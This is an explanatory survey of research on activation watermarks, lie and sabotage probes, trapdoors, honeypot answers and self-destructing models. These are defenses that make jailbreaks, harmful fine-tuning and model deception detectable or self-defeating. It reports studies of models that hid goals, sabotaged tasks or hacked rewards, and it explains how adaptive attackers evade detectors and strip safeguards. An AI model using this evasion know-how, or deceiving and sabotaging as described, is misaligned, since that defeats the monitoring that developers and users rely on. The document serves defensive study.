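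The 37% is an average over pairs of keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Aremu and colleagues think the remaining escapes are answers that produce a weak signal under any key. Attackers who prepared for four keys at once did no better on a fifth. Of the 16 prompts that escaped all four, 6 (38%) also escaped the fifth, though a sample this small is consistent with a true rate from 18% to 61%.

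In another test, attackers practiced on a different base model, Mistral 7B. Depending on the type of attack, 12% to 32% of their attempts got a harmful answer from an unmodified Qwen, and 0.2% to 13% got one from the watermarked Qwen without setting off an alarm. These figures are lower partly because they count every attempt, including those that produced nothing harmful.

Averaged over ten random seeds, the changes in the model's scores on seven benchmarks ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.2, with the largest loss on HumanEval, a coding test. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one GPU. Detection adds only a few multiplications to the model's own computation, whereas a separate classifier has to process every answer again. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, where its AUROC on ordinary harmful and harmless answers was within two points of the Qwen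 results.

At a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones wherever harmful answers are rare. The company would need either a second check on flagged answers or a stricter threshold, which would miss more harmful answers.

### Identifying which secret the model disclosed

A single direction can show only that the model did something forbidden. A company can identify which forbidden act it was by giving each act its own random direction and checking which one the answer's activations match best. This works because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. Aremu and colleagues tested this with 20 fictional people, each with a name, a date and place of birth, a short biography and a password-like secret. They fine-tuned a model to memorize these details and to move its activations toward a person's direction whenever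 it revealed that person's information. On harmless questions, the training pushed the activations away from all 20 directions.

The model had to learn new facts, so staying close to the original was no longer the aim. The researchers replaced the divergence with the ordinary loss for predicting text:

L = L(prediction) + λ × L(watermark)

To identify the source of a disclosure, the detector averages the similarity to each person's direction over the answer and picks the person with the highest average. It identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This step always picks someone, even if the answer discloses nothing, so the company first has to check whether the highest similarity exceeds a threshold.

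For that check, Aremu and colleagues treated each person's direction as a separate detector. On average, the detectors caught 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But the test had only 11,900 negative cases, so 0.01% is about one false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.04%. A company running all 20 detectors could also get up to 20 times as many false alarms as with one.

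The result is much better than for harmful answers in general, probably because a disclosure is easier to define. Each secret was a fixed piece of text that the model had learned together with its direction. The answers covered by a policy against helping with fraud have far less in common, and nobody has yet shown that separate directions can distinguish such policies.

### What the watermark has not been tested against

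None of these attackers got feedback from the real detector. A company can keep it that way only by hiding how it responds to alarms. Otherwise an attacker could, with enough attempts, adapt to the real key instead of a substitute. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the detector or read its contents. Publishing the weights would probably expose the key, because the training makes harmful and harmless activations differ substantially along the key's direction, and averaging can recover such differences. A company that suspects a leak can draw a new key but must then repeat the fine-tuning. Other defenses accept that attackers will search the model, and plant something in it for them to find.

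The effect of further fine-tuning on the watermark is also unknown. Duan's results suggest that the direction may shift, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that the threshold would need resetting even if the direction stayed the same. The watermark could be harder to repair than an ordinary probe. A company could fit a new direction to labeled examples, but this might partly recover the model's natural direction for harm, which attackers can find. Repeating the watermark training with the original key would avoid that problem but would change the model again.

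Mistakes by other classifiers affect both the watermark and its measured escape rates. The harmful and harmless responses came from the public BeaverTails collection, and a version of Qwen3Guard marked where the harm began in each harmful one. If a harmful response is labeled harmless, training moves its activations toward −w, which teaches the model to hide that type of harm from the detector. A GPT model judged which answers were harmful in the attack tests, so the reported escape rates leave out any harm it failed to recognize.

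In these experiments, the model gave harmful answers only when a user asked for them or, in the planted-secret test, asked for the information. Nobody has tested activation watermarking on misbehavior that a model starts itself, such as sabotaging a task or hiding a goal. The best evidence for such cases comes from studying existing activation patterns. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) found patterns that distinguish models trained to exploit flaws in their scoring from ordinary models, often early in an answer. They trained their classifiers only on fully honest and fully cheating versions of each model, but the classifiers' scores also rose with the share of cheating examples used to train other versions.

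In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. Their 163,016 training transcripts were labeled mainly by whether the final answer contradicts something already established in the conversation. To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They then compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes", since "No" is a lie if the agent has just sabotaged its task. In simulated tasks where some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions.

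Hollinsworth and colleagues also had two models deny the same hidden goal in the same words, when only one of them had it. A probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones, which no monitor reading only the text could do. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in a similar test, so the newer study's larger dataset and more flexible probes seem to matter. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately trained the goals into the models and used instructions to produce the sabotage, so it is uncertain how well the probes would work on goals that arise unintentionally.

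These results suggest that models hold information about their own lies and sabotage, and that a developer could link a secret direction to it. The training labels would have to reflect what the model believes, since a false denial can be worded exactly like an honest one. Keeping the direction secret would also protect against fewer threats. It stops outsiders from practicing on an accurate copy of the detector, but a developer who penalizes the model for alarms uses the real direction in training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe moved the model's activations to the probe's harmless side, but the model kept complying with harmful requests.

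## Planted weaknesses that give attacks a recognizable pattern

An activation watermark protects a model only while attackers don't know which direction to avoid. With trapdoors, an older idea from image recognition, the developer instead plants a weakness that is easy for attackers to find. Attacks that exploit it produce a pattern the developer already knows. Trapdoors don't cover misbehavior that a model starts itself, but they were an early test of whether a developer can steer someone else's optimization toward results that are easy to detect.

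### Trapdoors in image classifiers

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as a type of traffic sign. An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. To find such a change, the attacker's program alters the picture a little, checks whether the wrong label has become more likely, and repeats. Earlier defenses tried to repair or hide the weaknesses that these searches exploit, but stronger attacks kept defeating them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, added new weaknesses instead.

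The developer first chooses which labels to protect, from a single one to all of them. Each protected label gets its own trapdoor, a faint patch of random noise that the developer blends into some of the training pictures:

new pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × noise pixel

The number m is usually 0.1 inside the patch and always 0 outside it. When m is 0.1, a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a noise value of 50 becomes 185. To protect one label, Shan and colleagues used a small square in the bottom right corner as the patch. To protect every label, they made each trapdoor from five small squares scattered over the picture.

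Training then minimizes the sum of two errors:

loss = error on normal pictures + λ × error on pictures with a trapdoor

Training treats the protected label as the correct answer for any picture with a trapdoor, and λ sets how much weight these pictures get. If the trapdoor protects the label "speed limit", the classifier learns to label a stop sign that has the patch as a speed limit sign. Attackers plant backdoors the same way, but here the model's owner plants the backdoor.

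Next, the developer runs many pictures with the trapdoor through the finished classifier, records the activations just before the final output step, and averages them. This average is the trapdoor's signature. For each new picture, the detector looks up the signature for the label the classifier assigned and computes its cosine similarity to the picture's activations. As with activation watermarks, the detector raises an alarm if the similarity exceeds a threshold set on harmless examples.

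The defense relies on the trapdoor being a shortcut. When an attacker tries to make the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, changes that resemble the trapdoor, at least in their effect on the activations, should raise the probability of the wrong label fastest.

### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues support this with a theorem. They assume that adding the trapdoor to any picture produces the protected label with a probability of at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. They also assume that the attacker's picture produces nearly the same activations as a picture with the trapdoor (a cosine similarity close to 1). Under these assumptions, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − μ.

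A second version of the guarantee covers attackers whose pictures come from a different distribution than the developer's training pictures. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two distributions, the guarantee becomes 1 − μ − ρ. With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, for example, an attack that imitates the trapdoor works at least 92% of the time.

The theorem therefore shows that attacks resembling the trapdoor succeed. A detector needs the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor, which the theorem assumes but does not prove. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments instead.

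Those experiments used six standard attacks on four classifiers. The attackers could see the classifier's weights but not the detector or the training data, and they did not know about the trapdoors. These are the results with every label protected and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94–100% |
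| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 96–98% |
| Everyday objects | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94–100% |
| Faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95–100% |

Normal accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. False positives are a bigger problem for a system that attackers seldom target. The detector still caught at least 88% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2%, but even at that rate, most of such a system's alarms would be false.

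Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to remove the trapdoors. An attacker who knows everything about a trapdoor can train a copy of the classifier to forget it, then search that copy for weaknesses. On traffic signs, the detector caught only about 7% of the pictures made this way. But at most 6.7% of such pictures fooled the classifier actually in use, because planting the trapdoor had changed it so much. Pictures made on the original classifier, from before the trapdoor was planted, succeeded even less often, at most 3% of the time.

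### Attacks designed for the defense

After a conference accepted the paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the trapdoors with attacks designed to get around them. Shan and colleagues added the results to the final version and reported that both of Carlini's attacks effectively broke the basic defense. One attack required knowledge of the trapdoor's signature, which the other did not, and on the digit classifier it succeeded without detection nearly 90% of the time.

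Shan and colleagues then tried two repairs, which they describe as preliminary. Planting several trapdoors for each label helped only slightly. Comparing just a random 5% of the activations, and changing the selection often, worked better, but about 40% of the informed attacker's attacks still succeeded.

The trapdoor was the easiest way to cause a wrong label, and the six standard attacks used it because they were not designed to favor any particular way. The classifier's natural weaknesses were still there, so an attacker with a reason to avoid the trapdoor could use those instead. The high detection rates reflected how existing attack programs worked, and attacks changed as soon as someone studied the defense.

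This limits any signature attached to the most convenient form of misbehavior. Such a signature is reliable only if other forms don't work or if whoever is searching has no reason to look for them.

### Trap tokens in language models

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applied the idea to text classifiers, which attackers can fool by adding a phrase that pushes almost any text toward one label. The defender plants such phrases, called trapdoors, in advance, such as "queen gambit" for the label "positive". The detector examines the classifier's last layer instead of searching the text for the planted words.

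Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, adapted trapdoors to chat models. They targeted attacks in which a program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing it until the model complies. Such a program usually measures its progress by a loss that falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable. Du and colleagues chose 100 tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text and trained a LoRA add-on to shape this loss. Two of their training terms together aim for:

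η ≤ loss with a trap token ≤ loss without it − γ

Here η and γ are positive numbers chosen in advance. The right-hand side makes a string with a trap token look better to the attacker than a similar string without one. The left-hand side still keeps the harmful answer improbable. Another term makes trap tokens look like the best next change to the string, and a fourth makes the model prefer a harmless answer that doesn't sound like a refusal. The attacker's search should then either settle on strings that do not work or end with a string that contains trap tokens, which the company can detect just by searching the text of the prompt.

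Du and colleagues tried five attacks on three models with 100 harmful requests each, or 1,500 attempts. Without the defense, 53% succeeded. With it, 124 (8.3%) succeeded, but 109 of those contained trap tokens that made them detectable. The 1% success rate that Du and colleagues report counts only the remaining 15. Most of the improvement came from attacks failing, and the rest came from detecting the signature.

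The signature was also much less reliable outside one type of attack, Transfer, which produced 91 of the 124 successes. All 91 were traceable, which raised the overall figure to 88%. The trap tokens revealed only 18 of the 33 successes from the other four types. False alarms were rare on two of the models, at 0.23% of harmless texts, but reached about 5% on Vicuna, an older model for which the detector had to match strings instead of whole tokens.

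To test attackers who know about the trap, Du and colleagues let one attack program avoid some or all of the 100 trap tokens on Qwen2.5-7B. When it avoided all of them, only 1% of its attack strings contained a trap token, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack. The attacks still failed, which is a better outcome than with the image trapdoors, although the ordinary version of this attack had not produced any untraced successes on Qwen either. The transfer attack would be a harder test, since it often got harmful answers and was detectable only by its trap tokens. If it worked equally well without them, nearly a third of its attempts would succeed undetected.

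### Training a model to give useless answers

Whereas trap tokens mark the attacker's prompt, *Training with Honeypots*, which Samuel Simko and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the model's answer. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that looks valuable to an intruder. Here it is an answer that sounds compliant but has little practical use. In one example, a user asks how to write hate mail to a public figure and adds a string designed to defeat the model's safety training. The chatbot replies enthusiastically, recommending invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and an envelope addressed to the wrong city. Four automated judges rated this answer harmful, but a human did not.

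Simko and colleagues found that, without such training, models tend to assign higher probability to more harmful replies. An attack that gets past the safeguards is therefore likely to produce a usable answer. To change this, they built a dataset of 5,000 honeypots and added a preference for them to existing safety training methods, such as circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations are disrupted when it begins a harmful answer. The model should ideally give neither honeypots nor truly harmful answers, so they applied the same safeguard to both, and the added preference matters when that safeguard fails.

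The preference term is modeled on direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. The honeypot version may differ in detail, but the standard loss for such a pair would be:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(h) ÷ p₀(h)) − log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))])

Here h is the honeypot and y is a truly harmful answer to the same request. The model in training gives an answer probability p, and the original model gives it probability p₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference in brackets.

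The loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If training makes the honeypot 10 times less likely and the harmful answer 1,000 times less likely, the difference in brackets is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, although both answers have become rarer. The preference loss can therefore be used alongside a safeguard that suppresses both.

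The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B. On Qwen 3 8B, adding the honeypot term made attacks succeed slightly less often, and fewer of them produced answers that someone could act on. Human annotators also found the answers less actionable and often nonsensical. According to the lay summary of *Training with Honeypots*, performance on normal tasks held up. The reported drops in successful attacks and in the usefulness of the answers are averages across several models, defenses, attacks and judges, so some individual attacks may still get a usable answer. The ICML version describes the outputs as "reduced-actionability", a more cautious term than the "non-actionable" used in the April 2026 workshop version.

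Some loss of quality also occurs without any such training. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures it on questions with known answers, such as math problems, as the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when an attack has to get past its safeguards:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the attack) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

If a model solves 90% of the problems without safeguards and 72% after a successful attack, the tax (the share of its accuracy that is lost) is 20%. Because an attack can itself make answers worse, a useless answer is weak evidence that honeypot training is working, unless the same attack gets better answers from a model without that training.

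### Who can recognize a useless answer

A useless answer could count as a signature, since performance observably drops when the model misbehaves, but only if somebody can tell it from a usable answer. A person can easily do this with the hate mail example, but automated judges often cannot. Simko and colleagues say that most current judges wrongly flag their honeypots as harmful. They consider the judges that need little compute inaccurate and the large, accurate ones too slow.

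The honeypot adds little to detection for a company that already monitors its model with a judge that is cheap to run. The judge flags the honeypot's answer because it looks harmful, and it should flag a real harmful answer for the same reason. Honeypot training mainly reduces the harm that follows if nobody acts on the alarm. It also complicates safety testing, because a cheap judge will count harmless nonsense as a successful attack.

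Whether attackers notice depends on how they check their results. Many attack programs use an automated judge and stop when it reports success. One program that Du and colleagues tested counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so it wrongly declared success in 96% to 100% of cases against their defense.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) exploits this without retraining the model. When the model refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless decoy that looks like compliance, such as an innocuous message in Morse code. If another model finds the decoy unconvincing, the second model rewrites it. On one set of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the PAIR attack succeeded 57% of the time without the decoys and 3% with them. X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation, still succeeded 52% of the time, down from 100%. GPT-4.1-mini served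 as both attacker and evaluator in these tests, so an attacker with a different evaluator might be harder to fool.

Because a separate system writes these decoys, the company knows which replies are fake and can record who received them. A model trained on honeypots leaves no such record, so the company would have to recognize each honeypot from its text. An answer convincing enough to fool an attacker's judge will probably also fool a similar judge at the company. Tying the honeypots to a secret direction in the activations might let the company recognize them without alerting the attacker, but that combination would need its own tests.

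Attackers who read the answers themselves would immediately realize that the invisibly stamped ones were useless and try again. More plausible nonsense would take longer to detect, especially for someone without the expertise to check it. Repeated attempts could still produce a usable answer, because the training only makes useless answers more likely than harmful ones.

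## Loss of ability as the price of harmful fine-tuning

Someone who can fine-tune a model can undo its honeypot training and remove its refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Self-destructing models are designed to lose general ability when someone trains them toward harm. This loss is a signature of harmful fine-tuning, so it does not help detect a model that misbehaves without further training.

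### Blocking one task

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea for models that anyone can download. The goal was to let people adapt a model to approved tasks without making it easier to adapt to a forbidden one. Ideally, an attacker would do no better on the forbidden task with the released model than with an untrained network.

In each round of the training procedure, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the forbidden task for 16 steps, and the researchers then adjust the original weights so that the attacker would have done worse. A second loss preserves performance on the approved task. When the forbidden task has only two labels, training could make the attacker fail by swapping them in the model's predictions, but a real attacker would swap them back. The simulated attacker therefore recalibrates its predictions before the researchers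 measure its error.

The experiment used a tiny language model and short biographies with every pronoun changed to "they" or "their". The approved task was to identify each person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. Attackers who tried 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 training steps, did about as well on gender as they would have starting from an untrained network. The model could still identify professions. When the researchers tried to erase information about gender without simulating an attacker, fine-tuning restored the ability with no extra difficulty.

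Henderson and colleagues presented the method as a way to make attacks harder, and warned against overconfidence because attackers would adapt. The developer also has to know which task to forbid and have examples of it. Despite the method's name, its training does not make an attack damage the model's other abilities, an effect that later methods added.

### SEAM's three loss terms

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that links harmful fine-tuning to a loss of ability. A loss function measures how badly a model does on a set of examples, and its gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in opposite directions. A training step that improves the model's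 answers to harmful requests therefore worsens its answers to harmless ones.

The training minimizes:

total loss = L(unlearn) + α × L(refuse) + β × L(trap)

The trap term is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. The unlearning term makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker needs more steps to restore them and damages the model more. This term could ruin the model before any attack, so Wang and colleagues dampen it with a logarithm. The refusal term trains the model to answer the same harmful requests with refusals that GPT-4o wrote, which keeps the model's output coherent. The weights α and β are 1 and 0.01.

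To minimize the trap term, the researchers need to know how each gradient changes as the model's weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of these second derivatives would have about 49 billion billion entries. They estimate only the part they need, by moving the weights a small distance ε in a chosen direction d and measuring how the gradient g responds:

change in g along d ≈ (g(weights + ε × d) − g(weights)) ÷ ε

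In theory a smaller ε gives a better estimate, but rounding errors outweigh this gain when ε is too small. A value of 0.001 worked well. Much smaller or larger values either made the model perform worse before any attack or weakened the self-destruction.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its harmless gradient is (1, 0) and its harmful gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes the weights by (0.08, −0.06). To first order, which means treating the gradients as constant over the step, each loss changes by the dot product of the step and the gradient:

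harmful loss: 0.08 × (−0.8) + (−0.06) × 0.6 = −0.10

harmless loss: 0.08 × 1 + (−0.06) × 0 = +0.08

As the model gets better at harmful answers, it gets worse at harmless ones almost as quickly. But an attacker can protect performance on harmless answers by removing the part of the step that damages it. The remaining step, (0, −0.06), does not change the harmless loss but still lowers the harmful loss by 0.036, so the model keeps learning harmful answers, though more slowly.

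In general, if the cosine c is zero or negative, the protected step lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 × (1 − c²).

| Cosine between gradients | Rise in harmless loss, ordinary attack | Fall in harmful loss, protected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| −0.5 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| −0.8 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| −0.99 | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.100 | 0 |

The harmful and harmless gradients stop the protected attack only if they point in exactly opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.99 the attack could still work, but it would need about 50 times as many steps as at 0. The gradients also change during fine-tuning, while SEAM sets their directions only at the weights the developer releases. When Wang and colleagues projected the gradients of a SEAM model onto two dimensions, the harmful and harmless groups were more than 90 degrees apart in every part of the model they examined. This suggests that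 the gradients are opposed, but not exactly.

### SEAM's results on Llama-2-7B

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta. The researchers trained it with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails collection and 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca collection. They then attacked it by fine-tuning it for 250 steps on 1,000 other harmful examples. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, and four standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, measured general ability.

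In the hardest version of this test, SEAM's training covered 7 of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, and the attack used only the other 7.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Benchmarks, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Benchmarks, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
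| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack made the undefended model very harmful with little loss of ability. The same attack reduced the SEAM model's benchmark score to 26.6, about chance level on four-option questions. In a similar test, strong attacks made the model write strings of "to", "the" and "a", so a harmfulness score of zero here means the model is broken rather than refusing.

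The weakest attack is more worrying because it compromised the SEAM model with almost no loss of ability. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its benchmark score is above 30, and at the lowest learning rate the SEAM model scored 11.7 and 49.7. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B also met that definition at one learning rate each, although the attacks on them used familiar categories of harm. In all three cases the undefended model became much more harmful than the one with SEAM, so SEAM still helped, but a protected model does not always lose its abilities when it becomes harmful.

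Mixed training data weakens the signature further. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise harmless dataset, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6 and the SEAM model's to only 9.5. The SEAM model's benchmark score was 50.8, almost the same as before the attack. SEAM largely prevented the harm, but anyone monitoring the model's ability would not have detected the attack.

Harmless fine-tuning rarely triggered the loss of ability. After training on a sentiment task, the SEAM model scored 94.4% and the ordinary model 94.0%. On school math, the scores were 17.3% and 18.8%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless slightly raised the SEAM model's benchmark score. Even before any attack, however, SEAM itself lowered Llama-2-7B's benchmark score by less than a point and Llama 3.1 8B's by 6.3 points.

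Wang and colleagues also removed each loss term in turn. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to guessing even before an attack. Attacks damaged the model's ability less without the unlearning term, and hardly affected it without the trap term. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0001 had a similar effect to removing the trap term, and a strong attack then produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a benchmark score of 47.3. The trap term therefore makes strong attacks self-defeating, and unlearning alone does not stop them.

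### Attacks that protect harmless performance

The worked example suggests that SEAM is weakest against an attacker who also trains on harmless data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a loss on Alpaca examples to the attack. As they raised the weight of this loss from 0 to 0.2, the SEAM model's harmfulness increased from 3.1 to 9.4 and its benchmark score from 42.7 to 44.6. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 65.7 with the same added loss.

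SEAM still worked, but both of its results shifted in the attacker's favor. In the two-weight example, a weight of 0.2 would only slow the rise in harmless loss from 0.08 to 0.06 per step, so the protection was partial. The paper leaves for future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving ability. It also notes that SEAM depends on a suitable harmless dataset and that nobody has tested it on very large models. Replacing Alpaca with a collection of math problems gave similar results, so the choice of harmless data may not matter much.

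SEAM offers almost no protection when an attacker edits the weights directly to disable refusal. Such an edit succeeded 98% of the time against the SEAM model and 99% against the original. SEAM works by making training steps destructive, and this attack involves no training. Additional fine-tuning on more varied refusals lowered the attack's success rate to 36%.

The researchers also tried to repair a destroyed model, but training it on 10,000 examples, 50 times over, raised its benchmark score from 24.5 to 25.8 at most. The difficulty of repair offers limited protection, because someone who downloaded the model can go back to the original file and try a different attack.

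### Three other ways to make harmful training destructive

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method, self-degraded defense, which fine-tunes the model on harmful instructions paired with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online is paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. Another program checks that each answer is unrelated, so that a question about bombs is not paired with a chemistry lesson. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers must make these good answers less likely. Chen and colleagues expect the model's general ability to fall as well, because the good answers are examples of ordinary competent writing.

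The mathematical argument shows only that this loss of ability can happen under some conditions. In the experiments, Llama-2-7B-chat's score on the MMLU exam fell sharply after harmful fine-tuning and rose slightly after harmless fine-tuning. But the comparison does not include an undefended model's score after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the fall the method caused. The model also answers harmful requests with irrelevant text instead of refusing. A variant puts a fixed refusal in front of the irrelevant answer.

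CTRAP, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, designed for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, specifies exactly how the model should fail. They define a collapse loss that is low when the model predicts one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the text before it:

collapse loss = −average of log p("error" | preceding text)

During safety training, the developer calculates where one harmful step would take the weights, and measures the collapse loss there:

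total loss = safety loss(weights) + λ × collapse loss(weights − α × harmful gradient)

Here α is the size of the simulated step and λ is the weight given to the trap. The model should behave normally at its present weights but collapse if training moves them a short way in the harmful direction. After an attack, one model began its answer to a request for offensive words with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until it reached the length limit. The harmfulness score after a small attack depended heavily on α. It was 2.2% with α at 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.8% at 0.5.

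SEAM, self-degraded defense and CTRAP all address attackers who train on written examples of harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only harmful requests and an automatic score, and the model's own varied attempts provide the material. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, try to remove that variety. They measure it as entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain:

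entropy = −sum over tokens of p × log p

If a model gives the same refusal every time it attempts a harmful request, all attempts get the same score and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient available to the attacker is at most a constant times the square root of the entropy of the model's responses. They therefore use reinforcement learning themselves to train the model to have low entropy on harmful requests, while keeping it close to the original model on harmless ones.

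A second component makes the model deteriorate if the attack starts to work anyway. For each token of a refusal, the training target gives the intended token 99% of the probability and spreads the remaining 1% randomly over all the others. This hardly changes ordinary answers, but an attack that makes unlikely tokens more likely boosts random tokens along with harmful ones, which tends to produce nonsense.

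The table gives one result for each method. The harmfulness scores come from different tests, so they allow comparisons only within a row.

| Method | Model and attack | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, defended | Ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-degraded defense | Llama-2-7B-chat, 100 harmful examples | 80% | 0% | MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% |
| CTRAP | Gemma 2 9B, average over 100 to 500 harmful examples | 39.4% | 5.2% | Sample answer repeats "error" |
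| Token Buncher | Qwen2.5-7B, four types of reinforcement learning | 43–80% | 0–1.3% | Accuracy on harmful expert questions fell from 8.1% to 4.3–8.0% |

The 0% for self-degraded defense counts only answers with the highest harm rating, so some answers may still have been harmful. Token Buncher mostly prevented the attack from working, since the model hardly changed and its accuracy fell only slightly. The model lost ability more clearly when attackers fine-tuned it on harmful answers before using reinforcement learning. The defense was also weaker against unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, such as those set in invented scenarios, where 14% of answers were harmful. Adding some of these requests to the defensive training reduced that to 0.5% or less.

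### Durability in other researchers' tests

Most of these results come from the people who designed the defense, and tests by others have been much less favorable. Feng and colleagues attacked SEAM and CTRAP versions of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. On one set of harmful requests, 62% to 72% of the SEAM model's answers and 56% to 77% of the CTRAP model's were harmful, compared with 70% to 80% for the undefended model. Even before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's score on school math problems from 89% to 36%, and CTRAP lowered it to 60%.

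Those figures need some caution because they come from a competing method's paper, which used each defense's default settings. SEAM's designers tuned the learning rate for each model, and their Qwen2.5-7B version scored only 2.6 points lower on average across their benchmarks. But those benchmarks rely on multiple-choice questions and may miss damage to the longer reasoning that math problems need.

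*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that doesn't propose a defense of its own. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses. For each model, the researchers looked for the most harmful result that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This condition directly tests whether an attacker can make a model harmful without making it much less capable. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

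One of the five defended versions used TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's own tests. Chen and colleagues had already found that 10 harmful examples were enough to make 57% of a TAR model's answers severely harmful. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of such defenses by Stephen Casper and colleagues. It found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best defenses last for several hundred.

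None of the 21 models used SEAM, CTRAP or Token Buncher, so the benchmark is not evidence that these methods fail. But it shows that low harmfulness in a designer's own tests is weak evidence of durability. It also supports measuring harm and ability together, because without the limit on lost ability, the automatic judge rated some tampered models as harmful when they may have been too damaged to give useful help. MMLU-Pro alone is a reasonable guide to that damage, since a fall of at least 10% on it came with a similar fall on tests of instruction-following, conversation, math and coding in 79% to 89% of cases.

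### Quality loss without a trap

As with honeypots, a loss of ability does not prove that the defense worked, because harmful fine-tuning can damage an undefended model too. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers at a commonly used learning rate, and its score on school math fell from 89% to 33%. A much lower rate preserved the score, but the resulting model was less harmful than the first. Reinforcement learning produced a model more harmful than both, and it still scored 89%. The loss of ability in an undefended model therefore depends on the method of attack, and attackers can choose a method that avoids it.

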